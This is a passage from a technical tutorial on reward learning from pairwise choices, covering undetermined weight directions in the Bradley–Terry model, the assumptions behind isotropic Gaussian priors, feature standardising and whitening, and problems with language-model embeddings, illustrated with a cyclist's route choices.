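For noisy pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is a product with one factor per comparison:

p(D | θ) = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−αΔφᵢᵀθ))

The probabilities depend on the weights θ only through the products Δφᵢᵀθ. A vector v is an undetermined direction if Δφᵢᵀv = 0 in every comparison, because adding any multiple of v to θ then leaves every probability unchanged.

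If the feature differences are the rows of an n × d matrix, with one column for each feature, then the data leave d − r independent directions undetermined, where r is the rank of the matrix. The rank is the largest number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

This number can be large for language models. A common way to build a reward model, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to add a linear layer that turns the language model's final hidden state into a single score. If the hidden state contains 2,048 numbers, there are 2,048 features. With 500 comparisons the rank is at most 500, so at least 1,548 directions are undetermined, whichever options people choose.

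More comparisons help identify undetermined weights only if they contain new kinds of feature difference. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment has feature differences that are not combinations of those in the first, some incorrect weights fit all possible data from the first environment but not all possible data from the second.

The data cannot determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a comparison. When both responses answer the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. A feature that records whether the prompt is a medical question therefore has a column of zeros in the matrix of feature differences, and every value of its weight fits the data equally well. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for choice-modelling software, describes the same effect for a constant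 added to the utility of every option. Comparing responses to different prompts would make the medical feature vary, but a constant would still cancel. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) allows such comparisons and leaves the constant term out of its model for this reason.

### The route example

A cyclist chooses between two routes 20 times. The features are shade, quiet and gravel, each 1 if the route has it and 0 if not. Each time, one route is shaded and quiet, the other is neither, and both are paved. She always takes the shaded, quiet route, so Δφ = (1, 1, 0) in every row.

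The 20 rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and there are two undetermined directions. One is (1, −1, 0), which raises the weight on shade and lowers the weight on quiet by the same amount. The other is (0, 0, 1), the weight on gravel. The data constrain only θ₁ + θ₂. With α = 1, the weights (2, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (−3, 7, −50) all give her choice a probability of 0.98, although the third set describes someone who dislikes shade and strongly dislikes gravel. A posterior will still give an estimate for each weight, but only the prior can distinguish between these three sets of weights.

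### Directions that are determined only weakly

Features rarely coincide this perfectly. Suppose that on one of the 20 occasions both routes were quiet and she chose the shaded one, so that Δφ = (1, 0, 0). The rank rises to 2, and shade and quiet are no longer completely confounded. But only one choice separates them, and the rank doesn't show how little evidence that is.

The information matrix does:

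I(θ) = α² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the i-th observed choice. The matrix measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. For one choice, differentiating log p gives α(1 − p)Δφ, and differentiating again gives −α²p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ. Adding these terms over all the choices and reversing the sign gives I(θ).

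For a direction v of length 1, the information is

vᵀI(θ)v = α² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Δφᵢᵀv)²

which is zero exactly when v is undetermined. The eigenvectors of the matrix are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the amount of information along one of them. Shen and colleagues note that with plenty of data the inverse of the matrix approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the standard error along an eigenvector is roughly 1/√λ.

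For the altered route example, with α = 1 and every pᵢ set to 0.5, the part of the matrix for shade and quiet is

¼ × [[20, 19], [19, 19]]

The matrix has eigenvalues of about 9.63 and 0.12. The first corresponds to a direction close to the sum of the two weights, where the standard error is about 0.3. The second corresponds to a direction close to their difference, where the standard error is about 2.8. The data therefore determine the sum about nine times as precisely as the difference.

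An eigenvalue can also be small because the choices are too predictable. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so about 25 such choices contribute as much as one even choice with the same feature difference. Shen and colleagues compare predictable choices to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

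### Inverse temperature and the length of θ

All of this assumes that α is known. If it isn't, one more direction is undetermined, because the choices determine only the product αθ. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows this for a single comparison in which both α and the difference in reward are unknown. The information matrix for these two quantities has rank one, however many times people repeat the comparison.

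The usual remedy is to fix α at 1, so that the weights also reflect the expert's consistency, or to fix the length of θ at 1 and estimate α. Both choices leave the ratios between weights unchanged. A riverside route is worth three extra minutes of travel to a driver whether her weights are (−1, 3) or (−2, 6). But we can't conclude from the size of their weights that one person cares more about the river than another, because the second person may just choose less consistently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel decisions, therefore includes a fixed scale among the conditions for interpreting a route-choice model's weights.

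The confounding is more serious if α varies from one comparison to another. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People compare B with C much more carefully than they compare A with either. A majority picks the better option in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because the majority for B over C is much larger than the majority for A over C.

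The Bradley–Terry model allows a partial check for this problem, because it requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to zero. Xing tested such cycles using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could pooling votes from different people on different prompts. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that α is constant.

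### Choices that some weights predict perfectly

There is also no best-fitting value of θ₁ + θ₂, because the cyclist chose the same way all 20 times. With α = 1, the likelihood of her choices is 0.08 if the sum is 2, 0.70 if it is 4 and 0.95 if it is 6. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the sum grows.

The same happens whenever the choices are perfectly separable, meaning that some θ gives Δφᵢᵀθ > 0 in every comparison. Scaling up that θ always improves the fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) explains that there is also no finite best fit if some of the products are zero and the rest are positive. An unbeaten team has an infinite estimated strength for this reason. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) says that infinite estimates are the usual reason a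 fitting routine reaches its iteration limit.

An inconsistent expert can still make separable choices. If 500 comparisons have linearly independent feature differences, some weights θ make Δφᵢᵀθ equal to 1 in every row, whatever the choices were. A model with 2,048 features can therefore fit 500 random choices perfectly. Candès and Sur recount Thomas Cover's result that, in large problems with random choices, separation is almost certain once the number of features exceeds half the number of comparisons, so about 250 features are usually enough for 500 comparisons. The threshold is even lower when the choices depend on the features.

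A Gaussian prior restores a finite answer, but the prior then largely determines how long the estimated θ is.

### A procedure for checking the data

One can carry out these checks before choosing a prior:

1. Build the matrix of feature differences, with one row per comparison. Look for columns of zeros, which belong to features that never differed.
2. Put the features on comparable scales and compute the rank. Subtract it from the number of features to get the number of undetermined directions.
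3. Compute the information matrix at moderate weights, such as θ = 0, and list its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. For the original route example with α = 1, the eigenvalues are 10, 0 and 0.
4. Test for separability by maximising the sum of the products Δφᵢᵀθ, with every product at least zero and every weight between −1 and 1. A maximum above zero means that there is no finite best fit.
5. Describe each undetermined or weakly determined combination in words. If α is unknown, add the overall scale to the list.

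The third step uses moderate weights because the information shrinks as the choices become more predictable. If θ₁ + θ₂ were 6, the cyclist's eigenvalue would fall from 10 to 0.1, and the one combination of weights that affects her choices would look almost undetermined.

Computers seldom return an exact zero. The developers of the statistics program Mplus warn that rounding can turn a theoretical zero into a number as large as 10⁻¹⁰. They advise against relying on the determinant because it depends on the units of the variables. Instead, they compare the smallest eigenvalue with the largest.

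The eigenvectors help with the last step. Andy (2022) reported a smallest eigenvalue of about −7 × 10⁻⁸ in a model of how people choose transport, in a question titled *the second derivatives is close to singularity* on the user forum for the choice-modelling program Biogeme. Bierlaire, the program's developer, replied that either the model was not identified or the data varied too little, and that the eigenvector would help to find the parameters involved. When several eigenvalues are zero, the software may return any mixture of the undetermined directions, such as one that combines gravel with the difference between shade and quiet, so it is worth looking for simpler combinations that cover the same directions.

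These checks are needed even when the estimate looks plausible. Chiou and Walker show in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* that estimation by simulation with too few random draws can make undetermined parameters appear identified. They also distinguish parameters that the model can't identify from those that the particular data can't. The model can't identify the weight on a constant feature, so observing more choices won't help. But a few choices between gravel and paved routes would provide evidence about the weight on gravel, which is undetermined only because of the data. For the cyclist, the description in step 5 could read: "She prefers routes that are both shaded and quiet. Her choices don't show how much each of these matters, or whether she minds gravel."

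## Write down the Gaussian prior and what it assumes

The cyclist's twenty choices constrain only the sum of two weights, so any estimate of all three depends on the prior. For d weights, the isotropic zero-mean Gaussian prior N(0, σ₀²I) has the density

p(θ) = (2πσ₀²)^(−d/2) exp(−|θ|² / (2σ₀²))

where |θ|² = θ₁² + θ₂² + … is the squared length of θ. The formula is short, but it combines four assumptions that an observer could accept or reject separately.

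### The four assumptions

The prior is symmetric around zero, so each feature is as likely to be good as bad. This seems fair for gravel, which some cyclists enjoy and others hate. It poorly describes how people feel about minutes spent driving, because it gives half of the prior probability to drivers who would like a longer commute.

Equal variance means the observer expects the weights on all features to have the same typical size. This assumption depends on the features' units, because measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes makes its weight 60 times larger.

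If the weights are independent, learning that a cyclist likes shade doesn't change how much the observer expects the cyclist to like quiet. That may be wrong if people who ride for pleasure like both and people in a hurry care about neither. The assumption applies only before the observer sees any choices. Afterwards the weights are usually correlated, for example when the choices determine only the sum of two weights.

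The Gaussian shape makes very large weights extremely rare. A weight lies more than 3σ₀ from zero with probability 0.27%, and more than 5σ₀ about once in 1.7 million draws. If σ₀ suits most of the features, the prior nearly rules out a cyclist with one overriding concern, such as a fear of traffic.

### Interchangeable weights

Bou and colleagues describe the prior as a belief that no feature is more important than any other. Taken literally, this requires only that swapping any two weights leaves the prior unchanged, a condition that many other priors also satisfy.

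Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, studies the same question for sports teams, where a prior that distinguished between teams would be unfair. The probability that one team beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. In the terms used here, each team is a feature with value 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. Whelan requires the prior to be a proper probability distribution that stays the same if one swaps two teams, swaps winning and losing, or removes a team. Independent strengths meet these requirements if they all have the same distribution and it is symmetric about zero.

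The Gaussian meets these conditions, but so does a generalised logistic distribution. Using that distribution as the prior has the same effect as giving every team equal numbers of imaginary wins and losses against an opponent of fixed strength.

Interchangeability doesn't imply a zero mean or independence. Weights that all have mean 5 are interchangeable too, and Whelan notes that a Gaussian with the same correlation between every pair of strengths also treats the teams alike. For teams, this correlation only changes the effective variance, because games depend on differences in strength. For reward weights, it can matter much more. If two weights have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, their sum has variance 3.6 and their difference has variance 0.4, whereas both variances would be 2 if the weights were independent. An observer with this prior expects the cyclist either to like both features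 or to dislike both.

Zero means, equal variances and independence don't determine the shape of the prior. The table compares three priors with the same standard deviation σ₀. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, while the uniform distribution gives equal density to every value in a fixed range.

| Prior on each weight | Within 0.1σ₀ of zero | Beyond 3σ₀ | Beyond 5σ₀ | One of two weights at least twice the other in size |
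|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.0% | 0.27% | 1 in 1.7 million | 59% |
| Laplace | 13.2% | 1.4% | 1 in 1,200 | 67% |
| Uniform | 5.8% | Never | Never | 50% |

All three are consistent with the statement that no feature is more important than another. They differ in how often a feature hardly matters and how often one feature dominates.

### Independence with no preferred direction

One argument for the Gaussian comes from the study of measurement errors. In an 1850 book review, John Herschel assumed that errors in two perpendicular directions are independent and that errors of the same size are equally probable in every direction. Only the Gaussian satisfies both conditions. James Clerk Maxwell used nearly the same proof in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules, and historians suspect that he took it from Herschel.

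The proof is short enough to give for two weights. Let f be the density of each weight. By independence, the joint density is f(θ₁)f(θ₂). If there is no preferred direction, the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it must be the same at (θ₁, θ₂) as at the point on the horizontal axis that is equally far away:

f(θ₁) f(θ₂) = f(√(θ₁² + θ₂²)) f(0)

Divide both sides by f(0)², take logarithms, and write h(u) for the logarithm of f(√u)/f(0). The equation becomes

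h(θ₁²) + h(θ₂²) = h(θ₁² + θ₂²)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of u, so h(u) = cu and f(θ) = f(0) exp(cθ²). The density can integrate to one only if c is negative, and writing c as −1/(2σ₀²) gives the Gaussian.

Independence and the lack of a preferred direction are both needed to imply a Gaussian prior. Independent Laplace weights have diamond-shaped contours of equal density, so some directions are more probable than others. Two weights spread evenly around a circle have no preferred direction, but they are not independent, because knowing one fixes the size of the other.

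Having no preferred direction is a much stronger condition than interchangeability. It requires (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 to have the same distribution as θ₁. This may be reasonable if the features are the coordinates of a language model's hidden state and the analyst sees nothing special about them. It is harder to defend for minutes and river views, since few people would treat a feature that mixes delay and scenery the same way as either one alone.

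Maxwell justified the independence condition by saying that the velocity components "are all at right angles to each other and independent". Gyenis (2017), in *Maxwell and the normal distribution*, argues that he may have confused two meanings of "independent". Quantities are independent in value if one can change while the others stay fixed, as perpendicular velocity components can. They are independent in probability only if knowing one gives no information about the others, which doesn't follow from independence in value. It is easy to make the same mistake with reward weights. A cyclist's liking for shade can change while the liking for quiet stays fixed, but the two may still be correlated across cyclists.

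### The highest entropy for a given variance

Another argument for the Gaussian uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals −∫ p log p for a density p. Among all distributions of a single weight with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. With variance 1 and natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.42 for the Gaussian, 1.35 for the Laplace and 1.24 for the uniform distribution. According to the principle of maximum entropy, an observer who knows only the variance should choose the Gaussian, because any other choice would assume additional information.

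To prove that the Gaussian has the highest entropy, let g be the Gaussian density and p any other density with mean zero and the same variance. The logarithm of g is a constant minus θ²/(2σ₀²), so its average is the same under p as under g. The integral ∫ p log(p/g) therefore equals the entropy of g minus the entropy of p. This integral is never negative, so p cannot have higher entropy than g. The same proof works for several weights if |θ|² replaces θ², and it then gives N(0, σ₀²I), under which the weights are independent.

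The Gaussian has the highest entropy when the observer fixes the variance of a weight. If the observer fixes the average absolute size instead, the Laplace distribution has the highest entropy, and if the observer fixes only a range, the uniform does. Someone who has no particular reason to fix the variance rather than the average absolute size can't use maximum entropy to choose between a Gaussian and a Laplace prior.

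### How the Gaussian came into use

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used maximum entropy only to argue that rewards should be independent and identically distributed when no other information is available. They suggested a uniform distribution over a fixed range for an observer who is "completely agnostic", a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible rewards, and a distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for planning problems with a few valuable goals. Choosing a Gaussian therefore assumes that most states have negligible rewards. It isn't an especially good way to express that assumption, since it puts only 8% of its probability within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero.

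*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011) puts a Gaussian prior on the reward of every state. The prior can have any mean and covariance matrix. Qiao and Beling call it subjective, with the mean representing the observer's belief and the covariance representing confidence in that belief.

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) prefer Gaussian priors partly because they make finding the most probable reward a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. They inferred the rewards of two players in a simplified soccer game, using priors that were informative to different degrees. An agent that used the rewards learned under the least informative priors had no chance of winning, while the most informative priors gave rewards about as good as the true ones. The covariance structure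 seemed to matter more than the mean. If that holds elsewhere, assuming independence may do more harm than assuming a zero mean.

Ramachandran and Amir recommended a Gaussian prior for a particular kind of problem, but by 2025 Gaussian priors were being used as a way of assuming as little as possible. Bou and colleagues' description of the isotropic prior is one example from that year. Another is *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), which considers agents that train before their reward is specified and calls independent Gaussian rewards "very agnostic". However, this prior gives each state a variance inversely proportional to how often the state occurs in the training data, so a state that makes up 1% of the data has 50 times the variance of one that makes up half of it. Ollivier also finds that training only for Gaussian rewards of this general kind tends to produce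 unexpectedly narrow features.

### The most probable weights and the squared penalty

Many people use this prior without knowing it. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant. For the Bradley–Terry model, the most probable weights are therefore those that minimise

−Σ log p(choice i | θ) + (λ/2)|θ|², with λ = 1/σ₀²

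Statisticians call the result a ridge estimate, and machine-learning engineers call the second term L2 regularisation or weight decay. A narrow prior means a heavy penalty. For example, σ₀ = 0.1 gives λ = 100, while σ₀ = 10 gives λ = 0.01. Some programs leave out the factor of ½. Some also average the first term over the n comparisons instead of summing it, so the matching penalty is 1/(nσ₀²).

Setting the derivative to zero shows what the penalty does:

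θ = σ₀² α Σ (1 − pᵢ) Δφᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the i-th observed choice. The most probable θ is a weighted sum of the observed feature differences, so it has no component at all along an undetermined direction. For the cyclist, with α = 1 and σ₀ = 1, each of the 20 choices has Δφ = (1, 1, 0). The equation becomes θ₁ = θ₂ = 20(1 − p) and θ₃ = 0, where p is the logistic function of θ₁ + θ₂. The solution is about (1.32, 1.32, 0), with p = 0.93.

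The equal weights on shade and quiet and the zero weight on gravel come entirely from the prior, so they are not evidence of what the cyclist prefers. The Gaussian prior penalises the sum of squares. Among weights that sum to 2.65, an equal split between shade and quiet has a sum of squares of 3.5, the smallest possible, compared with 7.0 for (2.65, 0, 0). A Laplace prior penalises the sum of absolute values instead, which is 2.65 in both cases, so it makes every division of the total between shade and quiet equally probable as long as neither weight is negative.

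Other algorithms have implicit priors too. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's 2000 method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim extended the idea to several non-Bayesian algorithms. They found that one, which looks for a wide margin between the expert's policy and all others, corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and four more correspond to uniform priors.

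A zero-mean Gaussian prior fails when the expert is assumed to be perfectly optimal, as Qiao and Beling assume. The likelihood is then one for every reward that satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities and zero for the rest. The rewards that satisfy them form a cone, and the most probable reward is the point in the cone closest to the prior mean, measured relative to the covariance. If the mean is zero, that point is the tip of the cone, where the agent is indifferent to everything. A user can avoid this by giving the prior a nonzero mean, assuming a noisy expert, or reporting something other than the most probable reward.

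The posterior mean is the obvious alternative. In the two-state world with weights for staying in B and for moving, it is about (0.95, −0.33) when σ₀ = 1. This is a sensible estimate, but it makes the agent seem to dislike moving, whereas the original weights were (1, 0). The weight for moving is negative only because the cone extends further on the negative side.

With a noisy expert, the posterior mean reward can imply the wrong action. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the agent should always try to go right. Even though they centred the prior on the true rewards, the best action in the leftmost state was wrong under the posterior mean, while the most probable reward gave the correct action in every state. The mean failed because a noisy choice model gives some probability to every reward function, including those that contradict the observed policy, and the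 mean averages over them all.

Choi and Kim also measured how much the prior contributes. They drew the true weights for a simulated grid from a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 0.1, then estimated the most probable weights from ten short runs by an expert. In the smallest problem, with 36 weights, the estimates were an average distance of 4.45 from the truth with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the Gaussian prior. Guessing zero for every weight would have given about 1.9. Yet the policies computed from the two estimates were almost equally good, losing 0.13 and 0.16 of value compared with the expert's. In the five larger problems, the Gaussian prior gave better policies as well as better weights. The comparison favours the Gaussian prior because the true weights were drawn from the same distribution. Still, the smallest problem shows that a prior can greatly change the estimated weights while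 hardly affecting the resulting behaviour.

### What the prior implies about weights, outcomes and behaviour

This prior treats the features alike, but an observer who holds it expects some features to matter much more than others, without knowing which ones. For two weights, the direction of θ is equally likely to be any angle around the circle. One weight is at least twice the size of the other unless the angle lies within a 36.9° band in each 90° quadrant, so this happens in 59% of draws. In 13% of draws, one weight is at least ten times the size of the other. The gap between the largest and smallest weights widens with more features. Among ten weights, the median size of the largest is 1.83σ₀ and the median size of the smallest is 0.08σ₀.

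Equal treatment of the features also doesn't carry over to outcomes. Two outcomes with features a and b have rewards θᵀa and θᵀb. Under the prior, the covariance of these rewards is σ₀²aᵀb, and their standard deviations are σ₀|a| and σ₀|b|, so their correlation is

aᵀb / (|a||b|)

which is the cosine of the angle between a and b. Suppose that the cyclist now has three routes, and that the features are the fractions of each route that are shaded and quiet. Route A has features (1, 0), route B has (0, 1) and route C has (0.4, 0.4). The rewards of A and B are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.71 with the reward of C. The reward of C also has a smaller standard deviation, 0.57σ₀ compared with σ₀ for the other two. A route with neither shade nor quiet would have a reward of exactly zero in every draw. For Bou and colleagues, whose features are averages of a language model's internal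 states, the choice of model therefore determines which responses have similar rewards under the prior.

The prior probabilities of the cyclist's choices are unequal as well. If the cyclist always takes the best route, each route is optimal for a cone of weights. The isotropic Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the probability of a route is simply the share of directions in its cone, whatever the value of σ₀. Route A beats B if θ₁ > θ₂ and beats C if 0.6θ₁ > 0.4θ₂. Together these conditions cover 168.7° of the circle. Route B covers the same amount, and C covers the remaining 22.6°:

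| Route | Features | Best when | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | θ₁ > θ₂ and θ₁ > ⅔θ₂ | 46.9% |
| B | (0, 1) | θ₂ > θ₁ and θ₂ > ⅔θ₁ | 46.9% |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | Both weights are negative and neither is more than 1.5 times the other in size | 6.3% |

An observer with no opinion about the cyclist's choice might have given each route a probability of one third. Route C is improbable because only someone who dislikes both shade and quiet, to a similar degree, would choose it. If its features were (0.5, 0.5), its reward would be halfway between those of A and B, so its probability would be zero.

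The same calculation gives the prior probability of each policy. In the two-state world with weights for staying in B and for moving, the probabilities are 36% for going to B and staying there, 38% for always moving, 23% for going to A and staying there, and 3% for staying in whichever state the agent starts. The last probability is low because staying put is optimal only if moving is bad and staying in B is worth almost nothing. An analyst could instead choose a prior that gives every policy the same probability, but that prior would not be the same in every direction of θ.

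### Undetermined directions keep their prior

The prior isn't neutral, but it makes ambiguity easy to see in the posterior. Let v be a unit vector in an undetermined direction. The likelihood depends only on the part of θ perpendicular to v. Under the isotropic Gaussian prior, that part is independent of vᵀθ, the component along v, so the posterior distribution of vᵀθ is the same as its prior, N(0, σ₀²).

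With σ₀ = 1, the standard deviation of the cyclist's weight on gravel is still 1 after 20 choices, and would still be 1 after 20,000. The difference between the weights on shade and quiet also keeps its prior standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If the sum of those two weights is 2.65, as in the ridge estimate, 95% of the probability for the weight on shade lies between −0.06 and 2.71. The estimate of 1.32 doesn't show this range, so the whole posterior is more useful than its highest point.

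Bou and colleagues use the width of the posterior to measure non-identifiability. This width has to be compared with the width of the prior, because along an undetermined direction it is whatever the user set for σ₀. If the two widths are equal, the observed choices have provided no information about that direction.

This property depends on the Gaussian shape. Suppose the weights on shade and quiet have independent Laplace priors with variance 1, and the choices have fixed their sum at 2.65. The standard deviation of their difference then rises from 1.41 to 2.08, even though the choices gave no direct evidence about it. A large sum suggests that at least one weight is large, and under a Laplace prior the whole sum could easily come from one feature. Mark Kac and Sergei Bernstein each proved that if two independent quantities have an independent sum and difference, both must be Gaussian.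 So among priors with independent weights, only a Gaussian prior keeps the distribution of this difference unchanged whatever the choices show about the sum.

### An expert who might avoid reward

Zero mean and symmetry have a more troublesome consequence when the observer is unsure whether the expert is trying to get reward or avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner raises exactly this possibility. Suppose that α is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The likelihood of a set of choices is then the average of two products:

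p(D | θ) = ½ Π 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀΔφᵢ)) + ½ Π 1/(1 + exp(θᵀΔφᵢ))

Replacing θ by −θ swaps the two products and leaves the total unchanged. The prior is also the same for θ and −θ, so the posterior is too. Its mean is therefore zero for any data, however much the observer collects.

After the cyclist's 20 choices, the posterior has one peak near (1.32, 1.32, 0) and another near (−1.32, −1.32, 0). The observer has learned that she either likes the combination of shade and quiet and chooses well, or dislikes it and chooses badly, but this doesn't help an assistant choose for her. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the posterior mean reward. The value of any policy is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. If the average reward is zero, every policy has an expected value of zero, and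 the assistant has no reason to send the cyclist down the shaded, quiet route rather than the hot, noisy one.

Assuming that people probably seek reward helps, but observing their choices can't confirm the assumption. Because the prior over reward weights is symmetric, the choices have the same overall probability under both values of α. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.9 that α is 1 therefore keeps that probability, however many choices they see. The posterior mean is always 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it would be if α were certainly 1.

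Only a prior that isn't symmetric about zero can change this. Suppose the observer is fairly sure that people dislike delay, and gives the weight on each minute a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expert then takes the quicker of two routes that differ only by one minute. That single choice raises the probability that the expert seeks reward from 0.5 to about 0.72.

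## Scale the features and choose the prior variance

A standard deviation of 1 for a reward weight has meaning only once the feature has a unit. Suppose that two routes differ in length by one kilometre, and that the observer puts an N(0, 1) prior on the weight for distance. If distance is in kilometres, the difference in reward between the routes has a prior standard deviation of 1. If the observer switches to metres and keeps the same prior, that standard deviation becomes 1,000, because the routes now differ by 1,000 units. With α = 1, the observer would then be 99.6% sure that the expert takes the same route more than 99 times in 100. To keep the original belief, the observer would have to reduce the standard deviation of the weight to 0.001.

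### Standardising

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s. The mean cancels in Δφ, so only the division affects choices. A N(0, σ₀²) prior on the standardised weight is equivalent to a N(0, σ₀²/s²) prior on the original weight. "Equal importance" now means that the observer expects a typical difference in one feature to matter as much as a typical difference in any other.

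Skipping this step can distort an estimate without any visible sign. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and put N(0, 1) on every weight. All the estimates looked reasonable. But the variance of wrist circumference was 0.83 and that of abdomen circumference was 102.65, so the same prior was far more restrictive for the weight on wrist circumference. After they scaled each prior to its feature, that weight moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

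Standardising makes a feature's scale depend on the pool of outcomes, so a kilometre counts for more in a compact city than in a spread-out one. It also gives rare features a large boost. If 1% of responses have a property, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so adding it counts as a change of ten units, compared with two units for a property that half of them have. This boost may be appropriate for a feature such as threats of violence, but it is hard to justify for one such as semicolons. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) avoid this boost by keeping a difference of 1 between the two values of a yes-or-no feature and scaling all other features to a standard deviation of 0.5.

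### Whitening

Whitening gives every feature variance 1 and removes the correlations between features. It multiplies the centred features by a matrix W for which WᵀW = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the features. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that many matrices meet this condition. They differ only by rotations and reflections, so with an isotropic Gaussian prior on the new weights, each gives the original weights the same prior, N(0, σ₀²C⁻¹). Ollivier derives the same kind of inverse covariance, but with uncentred features, by starting from independent Gaussian rewards in every state and fitting the features to them.

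Under this prior, each uncorrelated pattern in the features contributes equally to the variance of the reward. That can imply strange beliefs about the original weights. Suppose that shade and quiet, after standardising, have a correlation of 0.9 across a city's routes. With σ₀ = 1:

| Prior on the weights for shade and quiet | Standardised only | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each weight | 1 | 2.3 |
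| Correlation between the weights | 0 | −0.9 |
| Standard deviation of their sum | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of their difference | 1.4 | 4.5 |

Under the whitened prior, a cyclist who likes shade probably dislikes quiet. Few routes have one without the other, so the difference between the two weights must be large to affect rewards as much as their sum does. I am reluctant to assume this negative correlation for real cyclists, who seem more likely to enjoy both. Whitening is easier to accept when the features have no meaning of their own.

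### Ten copies of one concept

If every feature's weight has the same independent prior, a concept measured by several features gets a larger prior variance than a concept measured by one. Suppose an analyst describes each response by one measure of accuracy and ten identical measures of politeness. The total weight on politeness is the sum of ten independent weights, so its standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.2 times that of the weight on accuracy. The prior therefore gives an 80% probability that politeness matters more than accuracy, before the analyst has seen any choices.

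Duplicating a feature weakens the prior's penalty on large weights. A weight of 2 on a single feature adds 4 to the sum of squares, but weights of 0.2 on ten copies of it produce the same rewards and add only 0.4. Standardising doesn't change this, because the copies already have the same spread. The analyst can average the copies into one feature or give each copy's weight a tenth of the prior variance. Whitening also works if the analyst keeps only the directions with nonzero variance, since the ten copies then become one feature.

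### Language-model embeddings

The coordinates of a language model's internal state have no natural units, and their spreads are extremely unequal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction carries 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. A few huge values cause this. They occur in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text, and can be almost independent of what the text says. Under an isotropic prior over weights on the raw coordinates, that direction contributes the same share of the prior variance in reward. An auditor who used this prior would therefore expect, before seeing any data, that the model's preferences mainly concern this one quantity.

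Dropping the first token (unit of text) that the model processes sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Averaging over tokens can hide the problem. If the first token always contributes a value M, the average over L tokens includes the term M/L, which varies only with the text's length.

Standardising helps when the imbalance comes from individual coordinates, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few of them dominate the similarity between embeddings. Standardising leaves the coordinates correlated, though, so a few directions can still carry much of the variance. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, but this scales up the directions in which texts barely differ, including any that are mostly noise. Analysts therefore usually discard the directions with the least variance,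 which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't care about them. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) keeps 256 of 768 directions, which hold 99.7% of the variance, and adds a small constant to each variance before dividing.

When one direction dominates the variance, capturing a high percentage of the total is weak evidence that the other directions are captured well. Delisle and Tan's reconstructions of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Whitening may also hurt predictions. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that it lowered accuracy for every model and dataset tested, by as much as 11 points. An invertible change of features can't alter the best fit of an unpenalised linear classifier, so the drop in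 accuracy probably comes from regularisation or the fitting procedure. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer either scaling can fit both, and should distrust any conclusion that appears under only one.

### The prior predictive check

Once the features have a scale, σ₀ needs a value. Few people have an opinion about the standard deviation of a reward weight, but they can often tell whether a predicted choice is believable. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends prior predictive checks for this reason. For pairwise choices, the check has four steps:

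1. Take a sample of real pairs of options and compute Δφ for each.
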